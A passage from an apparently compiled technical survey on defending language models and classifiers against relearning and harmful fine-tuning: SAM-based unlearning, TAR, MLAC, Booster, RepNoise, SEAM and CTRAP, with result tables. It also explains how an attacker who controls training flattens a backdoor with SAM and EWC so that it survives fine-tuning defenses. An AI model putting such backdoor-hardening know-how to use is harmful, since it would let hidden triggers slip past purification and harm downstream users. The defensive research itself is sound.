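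The main experiment used Zephyr-7B-beta, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The basic unlearning method was negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. Fan and colleagues then retrained the unlearned model on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set for one epoch, or on 20 examples for up to three epochs, and averaged the results over five random draws.

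They also compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forgetting loss:

- Randomized smoothing averages the loss over random changes to the weights, three per step in this experiment, instead of using the worst change.
- Curvature regularization penalizes the difference between the gradient at the current weights and the gradient a short way uphill.
- The gradient penalty adds the length of the gradient to the loss, as in the approximation above.
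- Weight averaging takes the mean of several sets of weights saved towards the end of unlearning.

The table gives the percentage of biology questions that the model answered wrongly, so higher is better for the defender. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses would get 75% wrong. The second column is accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 2 epochs | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
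|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 44 | 74 | 57 | 39 | 37 | 40 | 37 |
| SAM | 42 | 74 | 70 | 50 | 45 | 63 | 59 |
| Randomized smoothing | 41 | 74 | 65 | 50 | 41 | 46 | 42 |
| Curvature regularization | 43 | 75 | 62 | 44 | 43 | 59 | 52 |
| Gradient penalty | 45 | 73 | 61 | 44 | 43 | 58 | 43 |
| Weight averaging | 46 | 74 | 69 | 45 | 40 | 61 | 43 |

SAM did best or tied for best in every attack. If we count the knowledge as relearned once the error rate falls to 50%, linear interpolation suggests that relearning takes about 28 examples with NPO alone and 40 with SAM. With a threshold of 57%, it takes about 20 and 33. Under either threshold, relearning takes about a dozen more examples with SAM.

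Removal with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resists relearning better when the attacker repeats old examples than when the attacker adds new ones. Training on 20 examples for three epochs and on 60 examples for one epoch both give 60 exposures, but the error rate after SAM is 59% in the first case and 45% in the second. A test that varied only the number of epochs would therefore make the method look considerably more durable than a test that added new examples.

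The usual explanation does not easily account for the gradient penalty's result. The penalty is the same as SAM to a first approximation, yet after three epochs its error rate was 43% and SAM's was 59%. The difference may be due to tuning, but it could also mean that a small gradient at the final weights is only part of what makes SAM work.

SAM lowered the MMLU score by two points compared with NPO alone. Much of the loss in general ability comes from NPO itself, since RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three of the model's 32 layers, kept MMLU at 57%. But SAM hardly improved RMU's durability. It raised the error rate after relearning on 20 examples from 39% to 42%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the defense training only three layers while an attacker can change all of them. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 instead of 5 to 7 helped somewhat.

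The benefit was also smaller on MUSE, where the models had to forget news articles or Harry Potter books. The original news model scored 58.29 for reproducing the articles word for word. Unlearning lowered this to zero with or without SAM, and relearning raised it to 51.47 with SAM and 56.57 without. On the books, the original model scored 99.56, and the scores after relearning were 58.38 with SAM and 67.52 without.

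How well SAM works depends on $\rho$. On the books data, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score on the forgotten text after relearning from 58.38 to 52.96, but it also cut from 35.48 to 23.91 the score on material the model was supposed to keep. With $\rho=0.001$, the model recovered slightly more of the forgotten text than it did without SAM. Fan and colleagues write that a $\rho$ of 0.1 prevents effective forgetting, but in their table both measures of the forgotten text were zero before the attack, so the damage was to the retained material.

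These tables have no equivalent of a clean control, which here would be a model that never read the forgotten text, so we can't tell whether SAM removed more of the knowledge or made learning harder in general. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test that comes closer to separating the two. It splits the forget set into two parts, retrains the unlearned model on one, and measures how much of the other the model recovers.

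That paper also proposes that SAM's benefit is limited because it changes the model's internal representations mainly along their dominant components, the directions in which they vary most, and relearning easily reverses such changes. Changes along the minor components mostly survived, and adding them lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after the attack. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to erasing hallucinations from models that process images and text.

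To use Fan and colleagues' objective against a backdoor, a defender would replace the forgetting loss with the loss on triggered inputs labeled with the correct answers. In the two-weight example, this loss would depend on $v$, so its gradient with respect to $v$ would no longer be zero. But the defender would again need the trigger or a good substitute for it.

The closest test on backdoors so far is discouraging. In the retuning tests by Min and colleagues, SAM with BTI's reconstructed triggers failed to keep the backdoor from returning, while path-aware minimization with the same triggers mostly succeeded. The two methods choose the direction of their steps differently, which may explain the results. In the earlier one-weight example, SAM would stop at $w=1$, where the loss on triggered inputs reaches zero and the gradient vanishes. Path-aware minimization continues because it gets its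 direction from the stored backdoored weights. A real classifier's loss never quite reaches zero, but its steepest uphill direction does not necessarily lead back to the backdoor.

### Backdoors planted in flat regions

An attacker who trains the model can use SAM first. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues use it to make a backdoor survive the clean fine-tuning a future user is likely to do. Their attacker controls the whole training process and then releases the model, and so has more control than an attacker who can only add poisoned images to someone else's data.

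Sequential backdoor learning has two steps. The attacker first trains the model for 150 epochs on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, using SAM so that the loss on both stays low when the weights change slightly. The attacker then imitates the defender by training for another 100 epochs on clean images alone, with a learning rate ten times lower. This second step can include a technique from continual learning, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic forgetting. One such technique, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects the backdoor by penalizing changes to weights that mattered in the first step.

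Pham and colleagues tested the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 10% poisoning rate. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) after three defenses. Plain fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.01. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide the training of another.

| How the attacker trained the model | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
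| Ordinary training with SAM | 3.14 | 0.72 | 99.99 |
| Two steps with EWC, without SAM | 40.52 | 80.00 | 6.13 |
| Two steps with EWC and SAM | 100 | 100 | 100 |

SAM alone barely protected the backdoor against plain fine-tuning or NAD, but it protected it completely against FT-SAM. The two steps without SAM had nearly the opposite effect. Only the combination protected the backdoor against all three defenses. It also didn't reduce clean accuracy, which was 92.09% before any defense, compared with 91.54% for the ordinary model.

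The second row suggests that FT-SAM depends on the backdoored model being sharp. If the attacker has already flattened the loss, taking the gradient a short way uphill adds little. Pham and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that ordinary training gives backdoor neurons large weights and FT-SAM works by shrinking them. Both explanations are tentative because the table covers only one kind of backdoor.

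The method also worked for Blended, SIG and a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. On CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB road signs, the ASR stayed above 95% after each defense and was mostly at or near 100%. The method was less reliable on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. With EWC in the second step, FT-SAM left BadNet's ASR at 86.28% but lowered Blended's to 46.79%. The learning rate in the attacker's second step also mattered. At 0.01 and without EWC, the attacker's own clean training alone reduced BadNet's ASR to 7.07%.

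In these experiments, the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning. None of them removes the backdoor and then retunes the model on triggered examples, so they test whether it survives purification, not whether it returns after removal. They also use only defenses based on fine-tuning. Pruning, or exact purification with the real trigger, might still remove such a backdoor, but the experiments don't show whether the model would then relearn it faster than an ordinary one.

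The claim that backdoored models sit in sharper minima therefore probably describes backdoors inserted by ordinary training, not backdoors in general. Karim and colleagues' measurements may still be correct for the attacks they studied. Pham and colleagues did not compute Hessian eigenvalues, so they have not shown directly that their models are as flat as clean ones. They did find much smaller gradients early in clean fine-tuning, and both the ASR and the loss on triggered images stayed almost constant along the straight line from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned one. An attacker who controls training can evidently avoid much of the sharpness that FT-SAM relies on. FIP was designed around the same property, so a fair test of it would include models whose backdoors an attacker had deliberately flattened.

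## What is gained by simulating the relearning attack during removal?

SAM prepares a model for a short step that increases the loss, and path-aware minimization (PAM) prepares it for a short step back towards the backdoored weights. A retuning attack takes many steps, and the direction of each depends on the attacker's data and on where the previous step ended. A defender can prepare for this by simulating the attack during training and updating the model based on the result.

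### Two loops

This kind of training has one loop inside another. The inner loop copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would. If $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights and $L_{\text{att}}$ for the attacker's loss, the copy starts at $\theta_0=\theta$ and takes $K$ steps:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta_k).$$

The outer loop measures how well the attacked copy still behaves. It then changes the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time, and discards the copy. The objective is

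$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_K)\big]+\lambda L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the attacked copy still behaves well, and the objective averages it over attacks with different data and settings. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the loss on everything the model should still be able to do. Without it, the defender could satisfy the objective by damaging the model so badly that nobody could train it to do anything.

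The structure of this training comes from meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. The defender instead looks for starting weights from which the model learns one particular task, the backdoor, slowly or not at all.

### What ten simulated steps buy

Suppose $d$ measures how far a purified model is from its backdoor, the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12 a d^2$, and the backdoor returns once $d$ falls below 1. The gradient is $ad$, so each attack step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $d$ by $1-\alpha a$. If $\alpha a=0.1$, each step shrinks $d$ by 10%.

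A model trained to resist ten relearning steps has to start at $d=1/0.9^{10}=2.87$. It is at 1.00 after ten steps and 0.90 after eleven, so the eleventh step restores the backdoor. Training does not push the starting point further away because the outer loss is already satisfied at 2.87.

Starting further away also buys very little here. In the earlier one-weight example, every retuning step covered the same distance. Now the steps get shorter as the model approaches the backdoor, and doubling the starting distance adds fewer than seven steps. The alternative is to make the attacker's steps less effective. If the defense reduces $a$ to a tenth, each step shrinks the distance by only 1%, and an attacker starting from 2.87 needs about 105 steps. This table shows the starting distance the model needs in each case:

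| Attack steps to withstand | 10% per step | 1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 1.11 |
| 64 | about 850 | 1.90 |
| 500 | about 8 × 10²² | 152 |

Slowing the attack is the better strategy, but the attacker can respond by raising the learning rate. A tenfold increase brings $\alpha a$ back to 0.1, and the backdoor again returns at step 11.

There is a limit to this if the attacker wants to keep the model useful. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. Suppose this product is 0.5 for the clean task at the original learning rate. The attacker can then raise the rate by a little less than a factor of four before clean accuracy collapses, and needs about 26 steps. The defense therefore keeps part of its gain, provided it flattened the backdoor's loss and not the clean loss along with it. (An attacker who uses Adam, a common optimizer, may not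 have to raise the learning rate at all. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which can cancel out a general reduction in the gradient.)

### The first-order shortcut

To update the original weights, the outer loop needs to know how a change in $\theta$ affects the loss at $\theta_K$. For plain gradient descent, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_K)=(I-\alpha H_0)(I-\alpha H_1)\cdots(I-\alpha H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_K),$$

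where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $k$. Software can compute this product without writing out any Hessian, but it has to keep information from every step of the attack. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the weights alone take 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing them for 64 steps would take about a terabyte.

The first-order approximation replaces every bracket with the identity matrix $I$, so the defender computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it unchanged to the original weights. PAM and SAM use the same approximation for their single step.

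The approximation ignores how changing the starting point affects the attacker's own steps. In the example with 10% shrinkage, moving the starting point by 1 moves the model after ten steps by only 0.35, but the approximation treats the two movements as equal, so its result has the right direction but is too large by a factor of 2.87. In a real network the brackets stretch some directions more than others, so the approximation can also get the direction wrong, and the error may grow as the simulated attack gets longer.

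### From MLAC to AntiDote

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) in *Self-Destructing Models*. They trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to recognize people's professions from short biographies while making it hard to fine-tune the model to identify their gender. Simulating 16 attack steps during training kept the model close to the level of a randomly initialized one at identifying gender, even though the test attackers searched for the best settings and trained for up to 1,000 steps. A similar adversarial loss without simulated attack steps gave no protection.

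Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, added a simulated attack to existing methods for making image generators forget nudity, cartoon characters or painting styles. For a single attack step, their outer loss includes

$$-L_{\text{att}}(\theta)+\alpha\lVert\nabla L_{\text{att}}(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

up to a small error. Training therefore raises the attacker's loss and also shrinks the attacker's gradient. Gao and colleagues differentiate through the attack exactly, whereas the first-order shortcut would keep the term that shrinks the gradient at half strength.

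Versions of Stable Diffusion unlearned with and without the simulated attack were then fine-tuned on harmful images. With one unlearning method, 26% of the images generated from test prompts showed nudity after 100 steps, compared with 56% without the simulated attack. After 300 steps, the figures were 33% and 56%. With another method, they were 49% and 54% after 300 steps, so simulating the attack mostly just delayed relearning.

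Booster applies the idea to language models that a company fine-tunes on its customers' data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, combine training on refusals with a penalty on the amount by which one attack step lowers the loss $h$ on harmful answers:

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{refuse}}(\theta)+\lambda\left[h(\theta)-h\!\left(\theta-\alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right].$$

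For small steps the penalty is about $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert$, so Booster is closely related to the gradient penalty that Fan and colleagues found less durable than SAM for unlearning. The first-order shortcut loses little accuracy here because the simulated step has a fixed length, which makes the dropped term of order $\alpha^2$. Each update takes three forward and backward passes, one on refusals and two on harmful answers. Huang and colleagues report harmful scores up to 17.26% lower on average than with Vaccine, their earlier defense, which perturbs the model's internal activations. They also note that PAM uses a similar normalized step.

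Antibody, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), adjusts the strength of Booster's penalty at every update, setting it to zero when refusal training already flattens the harmful loss enough. It then gives suspicious examples less weight while the model learns the customer's data, which works only if the defender controls that later training. *A Few Steps Further*, a survey by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), describes another recent defense, AntiDote, which trains against harmful LoRA adapters generated from the model's activations.

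### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), the most thorough version of this simulation for a language model. In their main experiments, they removed hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to keep fine-tuning from bringing it back. These experiments did not involve a backdoor.

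Training has two stages. The first applies an initial safeguard that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards fixed random vectors. The second runs 750 outer steps, each with a simulated attack of 64 steps that can change all the weights. For biology, the simulated attacks train the model either on one of two biology datasets or on ordinary text followed by biology text, switching at a random point. They use the AdamW optimizer with one of two learning rates. The outer loss is computed on hazardous text not used in the simulated attack, so the model cannot achieve a low loss merely by resisting particular examples.

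Tamirisa and colleagues save computation by measuring the outer loss at several points along the same attack, for example after every fourth step. One 64-step run then replaces 16 attacks of different lengths. Measuring at several points also trains the model to resist throughout the attack, not only at its last step.

The choice of outer loss made a large difference. MLAC uses the attacker's loss with its sign reversed. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps, but the loss stayed low later in the attack. Raising the loss without limit can also make training diverge. They therefore maximized entropy instead, which is highest when the model assigns equal probability to every possible next token. After enough training, this blocked the simulated attacker throughout its run. In biology, their adaptation of MLAC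 to the same model was less resistant and lost more general knowledge than their own method.

To preserve other abilities, TAR uses the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a penalty on changes to the model's activations:

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta;x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_G}(x)\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations on ordinary text $x$, and $\theta_G$ for the weights after the initial safeguard.

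#### Resistance to attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology model with 26 attacks and the other two models with 24 each. Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones. They varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and data, and some used LoRA. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with RMU as an example of ordinary unlearning. The hazardous questions come from WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. The general knowledge score comes from MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

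| Field | Model | General knowledge | Hazardous questions, before attack | Hazardous questions, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | No defense | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | No defense | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
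| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Relearning almost completely undid RMU in biology and chemistry, while the TAR models stayed near chance in two of the three fields. This resistance clearly comes from the simulated attacks. With only the initial safeguard, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 27.3% before the relearning attacks to 61.6% after them. With only the simulated attacks, it fell from 47.3% to 35.5%. The initial safeguard therefore accounts for most of the removal, and the simulated attacks make the removal hard to undo.

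However, an average over attacks overstates the protection, because a real attacker would choose the most effective one. Two of the 26 biology attacks trained only on ordinary text, and two used a learning rate that was a tenth of the lower simulated rate. TAR was less reliable against LoRA, which none of the simulated attackers used, and against some learning rates that were not simulated.

How well the defense works depends heavily on which attacks are simulated. An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that combined biology text with ordinary text, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training. Accuracy after the two test attacks of this kind fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The test attacks used the two kinds of text in the opposite order from the simulated ones, so the training did not have to include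 the exact sequence, but the defenders did have to know to include an attack of this kind.

When Tamirisa and colleagues lengthened the simulated attack (the inner loop) from 8 to 64 steps, the real attacker's loss stayed high for longer. Across five runs with differently shuffled data, the loss remained flat for about 500 steps and then began to vary between runs. In the example above, a defense that relied on distance alone could not have protected against 500 real steps after simulating only 64, so TAR probably also slows or blocks the attacker's progress.

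Those figures come from a corrected version of the work, which followed outside tests of the original models. A bug had caused the test attacks to reuse data orders from the simulated attacks. With new orders, resistance at 1,000 steps was less consistent. Other researchers later tested TAR and Booster and found further weaknesses.

A low score after an attack can also mean that the attack broke the model. Tamirisa and colleagues note that where hazardous knowledge stayed low after the attack, general knowledge was low too. This would thwart an attacker who wants a working model, but it could also break the model of an ordinary user whose data happened to contain hazardous text.

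#### Refusals

TAR was much worse at preserving a behaviour than at blocking knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues used it to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct keep refusing harmful requests, with 100 outer steps and a loss that rewards the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 541 harmful conversations for ten epochs, which took about 170 steps in four of the five test attacks.

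After fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR had also made the model easier to misuse before any fine-tuning, when 31.4% of attempts succeeded instead of 14.7%. Its score on MT-Bench fell from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR therefore gave little protection for the damage it did. This matters for backdoors because refusing a request is closer to typical backdoor behaviour than answering biology questions is. However, the training was much shorter than in the knowledge experiments and the outer loss was different, so the two results do not show how well TAR could protect refusals with more effort.

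#### What TAR costs

General knowledge fell by 12.6 points for biology, 11.7 for chemistry and 7.5 for cybersecurity, an average of 10.6. Most of the protection can be kept with a smaller loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues gave the simulated attacks a quarter of their usual weight in the biology training, general knowledge fell by 4.8 points, and accuracy on hazardous questions after the attacks was 39.9%, compared with 35.2% at the usual weight. In this setting, the usual weight lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by a further 4.7 points and general knowledge by a further 7.8.

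The models could still learn harmless material. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biology model's accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous knowledge score rose by only two points. The learning rate was a tenth of the lower rate used in the simulated attacks, so this is a mild test of whether users could still adapt the model.

TAR needed eight 80-gigabyte A100 graphics cards. Tamirisa and colleagues used the first-order shortcut and added up the outer gradients as they went, which avoids storing the whole attack. Even so, 750 outer steps with 64 attack steps each add up to 48,000 simulated attack steps, 96 times as many as in one of the 500-step test attacks. Doubling the length of the inner loop would add roughly 48,000 more steps for the defender, while an attacker could double the length of the real attack with 500 more.

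### The objective for a backdoor

A defender who knows the trigger could use the same two loops on the poisoned coding assistant. The inner loop would train a copy on a set $T_{\text{bad}}$ of questions that end with the debugging comment and have the attacker's command as their answer, mixed with clean questions $C$. The outer loss would use a set $T_{\text{good}}$ of different questions with the same comment and correct answers:

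$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\theta_k;T_{\text{good}})\right]+\lambda_1\,\ell(\theta;T_{\text{good}})+\lambda_2\,\ell(\theta;C),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on the answers and $\theta_k$ are the weights after $k$ steps of training on $T_{\text{bad}}$ and $C$. The average over $k$ asks for correct answers throughout the attack. Correct answers are a better target here than TAR's maximum entropy, because a model that produced random text after the trigger would still be showing a backdoor of sorts.

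Without the first term, this is exact purification. An experiment could therefore train one model with the first term and one without it, then retune both alongside a clean control. Only immunization would protect the coding assistant for long, and the simulated attacks would have achieved it if the model trained against them learned the backdoor more slowly than the clean control.

Nobody seems to have published such a test on a language-model backdoor, so we don't know whether TAR's resistance would extend to backdoors. Preventing a model from relearning a backdoor might be easier than preventing it from relearning a whole field of knowledge, because the defender has to block only one response to one trigger, but it might also be harder, because the attacker needs so few examples. Even a successful defense would cover only the triggers it was trained on, and an attacker who holds the weights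 could insert a new backdoor with another trigger. Simulated attacks therefore seem better suited to defending against leftover poison in a downstream user's data, where the trigger stays the same.

A defender who does not know the trigger needs a stand-in for it in both $T_{\text{bad}}$ and $T_{\text{good}}$. The stand-in could be a reconstructed trigger, a change to the model's activations, or a planted trigger like "BadMagic". The defender also has to guess the attacker's answer, since the inner loop cannot train a copy towards an unknown behaviour.

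Simulating the relearning attack requires more of a stand-in trigger than ordinary purification does. Training the copy on the stand-in has to change the weights in much the same way as training it on the real trigger would, or the defense will block the wrong changes. Iwahana and colleagues found that removing a planted trigger also suppressed hidden ones when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, which is encouraging because an attacker could do either. But they compared how different triggers affect a model's activations, not how the weights change as the model learns them.

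## Can a model be made unable to use relearning data?

A simulated attack prepares a model for training runs that resemble the simulated one. Other defenses change how the model responds to the unwanted examples, so that it learns little from them, learns very slowly, or loses its other abilities as it learns. Researchers built most of these defenses to stop people from fine-tuning language models to answer harmful requests. The results involve no triggers, so they don't directly show that the defenses would work against backdoors.

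### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Rosati, Wehner and others, proposes four conditions for calling a model immunized. The right-hand column adapts them to a removed backdoor.

| Condition | Harmful fine-tuning | Removed backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmfulness stays below a chosen limit during the attack | The ASR stays below a limit for longer than in a clean control |
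| Stability | The model does harmless tasks about as well as before | Clean accuracy holds up, and triggered questions get correct answers |
| Generalization | Resistance extends to examples the defender did not use | Resistance extends to new questions with the trigger, and ideally to other triggers |
| Trainability | The model learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as before | This includes tasks in which a certain phrase calls for a certain response |

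Resistance is strong if harmfulness stays below the limit however long the attacker trains, and weak if the attacker can cross the limit but only after more steps than their budget allows. The definition excludes attackers who could train their own model from scratch.

A model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected from relearning the backdoor. But users who want to fine-tune it for harmless purposes would then have a reason to undo the defense.

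### Representation noising

RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*, tries to remove the information that a model would use to produce harmful answers. Its objective has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary loss on harmless examples, $\ell_{\text{stability}}$, which preserves the model's other abilities.
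2. Compute the loss on harmful questions with harmful answers, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$. The minus sign makes training raise this loss.
3. Collect the model's activations on the harmful text, layer by layer, and measure how much their distribution differs from random Gaussian noise. This difference is $\ell_{\text{noise}}$.
4. Change the weights to lower the weighted sum.

Steps 1 and 2 alone can make harmful answers unlikely while leaving intact the activations that produce them, and later fine-tuning can use those activations again. Step 3 is meant to prevent this.

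It measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions using samples from each:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(n,n')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,n).$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are activations, $n$ and $n'$ are noise samples, and the kernel $k$ measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the noise samples are −1 and 1, all the activations are 0, and $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. Both sets average 0, but the squared MMD, averaged over all pairs, is 0.35 because the activations have no spread. It would be zero if the activations were also −1 and 1. RepNoise combines several kernels.

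Activations can still carry the information when the MMD is low. A network computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so the activations can look like noise as a whole while each text still has its own recognizable pattern.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning the model on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers. The table gives the average harmfulness score from a classifier, from 0 to 1, for the lowest and highest of three learning rates.

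| Model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, low rate | 10,000 examples, low rate | 1,000 examples, high rate | 10,000 examples, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Random starting weights | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The noise term matters, but missing information alone is hard to accept as the explanation for the result. The model with random weights contained no information about harmful answers, yet it learned to imitate them from the same data. Rosati and colleagues consider it a poor control because it merely copies the style of the training text. Still, RepNoise must do more than remove information. It probably also leaves the weights where this particular training makes little progress, which would be immunization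 as well as removal.

The depth of the changes in the network also matters. When the team froze the first layers during RepNoise training, the weakest attack raised the score to 0.73, above the undefended model's 0.47. Freezing layers 20 to 31 instead made almost no difference. The team also trained a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless inputs by the model's activations. The classifier was less accurate on a model treated with an earlier version of RepNoise than on the undefended model, and fine-tuning on harmful data did not restore its accuracy.

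RepNoise lowered scores on common benchmarks by at most two points. The defended model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the undefended one did. But learning one of them weakened the defense, and the mildest attack then reached 0.27 instead of 0.08.

RepNoise generalized to a limited extent. It worked on five categories of harm left out of its training, with scores of at most 0.14, but all five came from BeaverTails, and a different set of harmful questions broke the defense. Training against harmful answers also gave no protection against fine-tuning for toxic text. The method needs paired safe and unsafe examples and is sensitive to its settings, and higher learning rates with more data can still defeat it.

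### Making relearning destructive

Self-destruction lets the attacker make progress but is meant to leave the resulting model useless. Henderson and colleagues used the term for models that resist learning one task, whereas in newer methods the attacker's training damages the whole model.

SEAM, described by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, links the harmful and harmless tasks through their gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM minimizes their cosine similarity:

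$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\frac{g_a^\top g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

When the cosine similarity is −1, the gradients point in opposite directions. An attack step with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta g_a$ from the weights, which changes the harmless loss by about $-\eta\,g_a^\top g_b$. With unit-length gradients, a cosine similarity of −0.5 and $\eta = 0.1$, the step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.05.

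The full objective adds two terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage in the process. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Minimizing the cosine directly would require second derivatives, so Wang and colleagues estimate its gradient by recomputing $g_a$ and $g_b$ at slightly shifted weights. The cosine term roughly tripled training time.

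They fine-tuned a defended Llama-2-7B on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had left out. The table gives percentages, with general ability averaged over four benchmarks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defense | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, no defense | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 3.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
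| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

The collapse begins only at the higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.00005, the model resists the harmful data and keeps most of its ability. Before any attack, SEAM lowers general ability by less than a point. After harmless fine-tuning, the defended model did about as well as the undefended one on most tasks, but it solved 17.3% of school mathematics problems, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model.

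A mixed attack is closer to the retuning attack on a backdoor. When a fifth of the data was harmful and the rest harmless, SEAM held harmfulness to 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without a defense. General ability hardly changed, so this was resistance without self-destruction. The gradients suggest why. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are equally long and exactly opposed, and a share $p$ of the data is harmful, the combined gradient is

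$$p\,g_a+(1-p)\,g_b=(2p-1)\,g_a.$$

For $p$ below one half, this points away from the harmful behaviour, and the harmless examples cancel the attack. But SEAM enforces the opposition only during its training. As the attacker changes the weights, the two gradients can become less opposed.

*CTRAP* (2025) trains a model to collapse under harmful fine-tuning by simulating one step of that fine-tuning. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, training then changes the original weights so that, after this step, the model would respond to ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. TAR has the opposite goal, a model that stays safe after an attack. In *CTRAP*'s curves, a measure of collapse rose as the model learned harmful answers. It rose more slowly on mixed data and stayed low on harmless data, so ordinary fine-tuning did not trigger the collapse. The simulated step adds at least one gradient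 computation to each update.

SDD uses ordinary training to teach the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but unrelated harmless text. An attacker who wants real answers has to undo this habit, and the designers intend that to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. The link between undoing the habit and the damage is less direct than in SEAM, because SDD's training doesn't measure whether the damage occurs. When Zloczower and colleagues trained models defended with CTRAP or SDD for longer, every one ended up more harmful than when it was released.

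### Slowing gradient descent

Spectral methods try to shape the loss so that gradient descent needs many steps. They work on the curvature of the loss, measured by the singular values of the Hessian. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. For a loss that curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate satisfies

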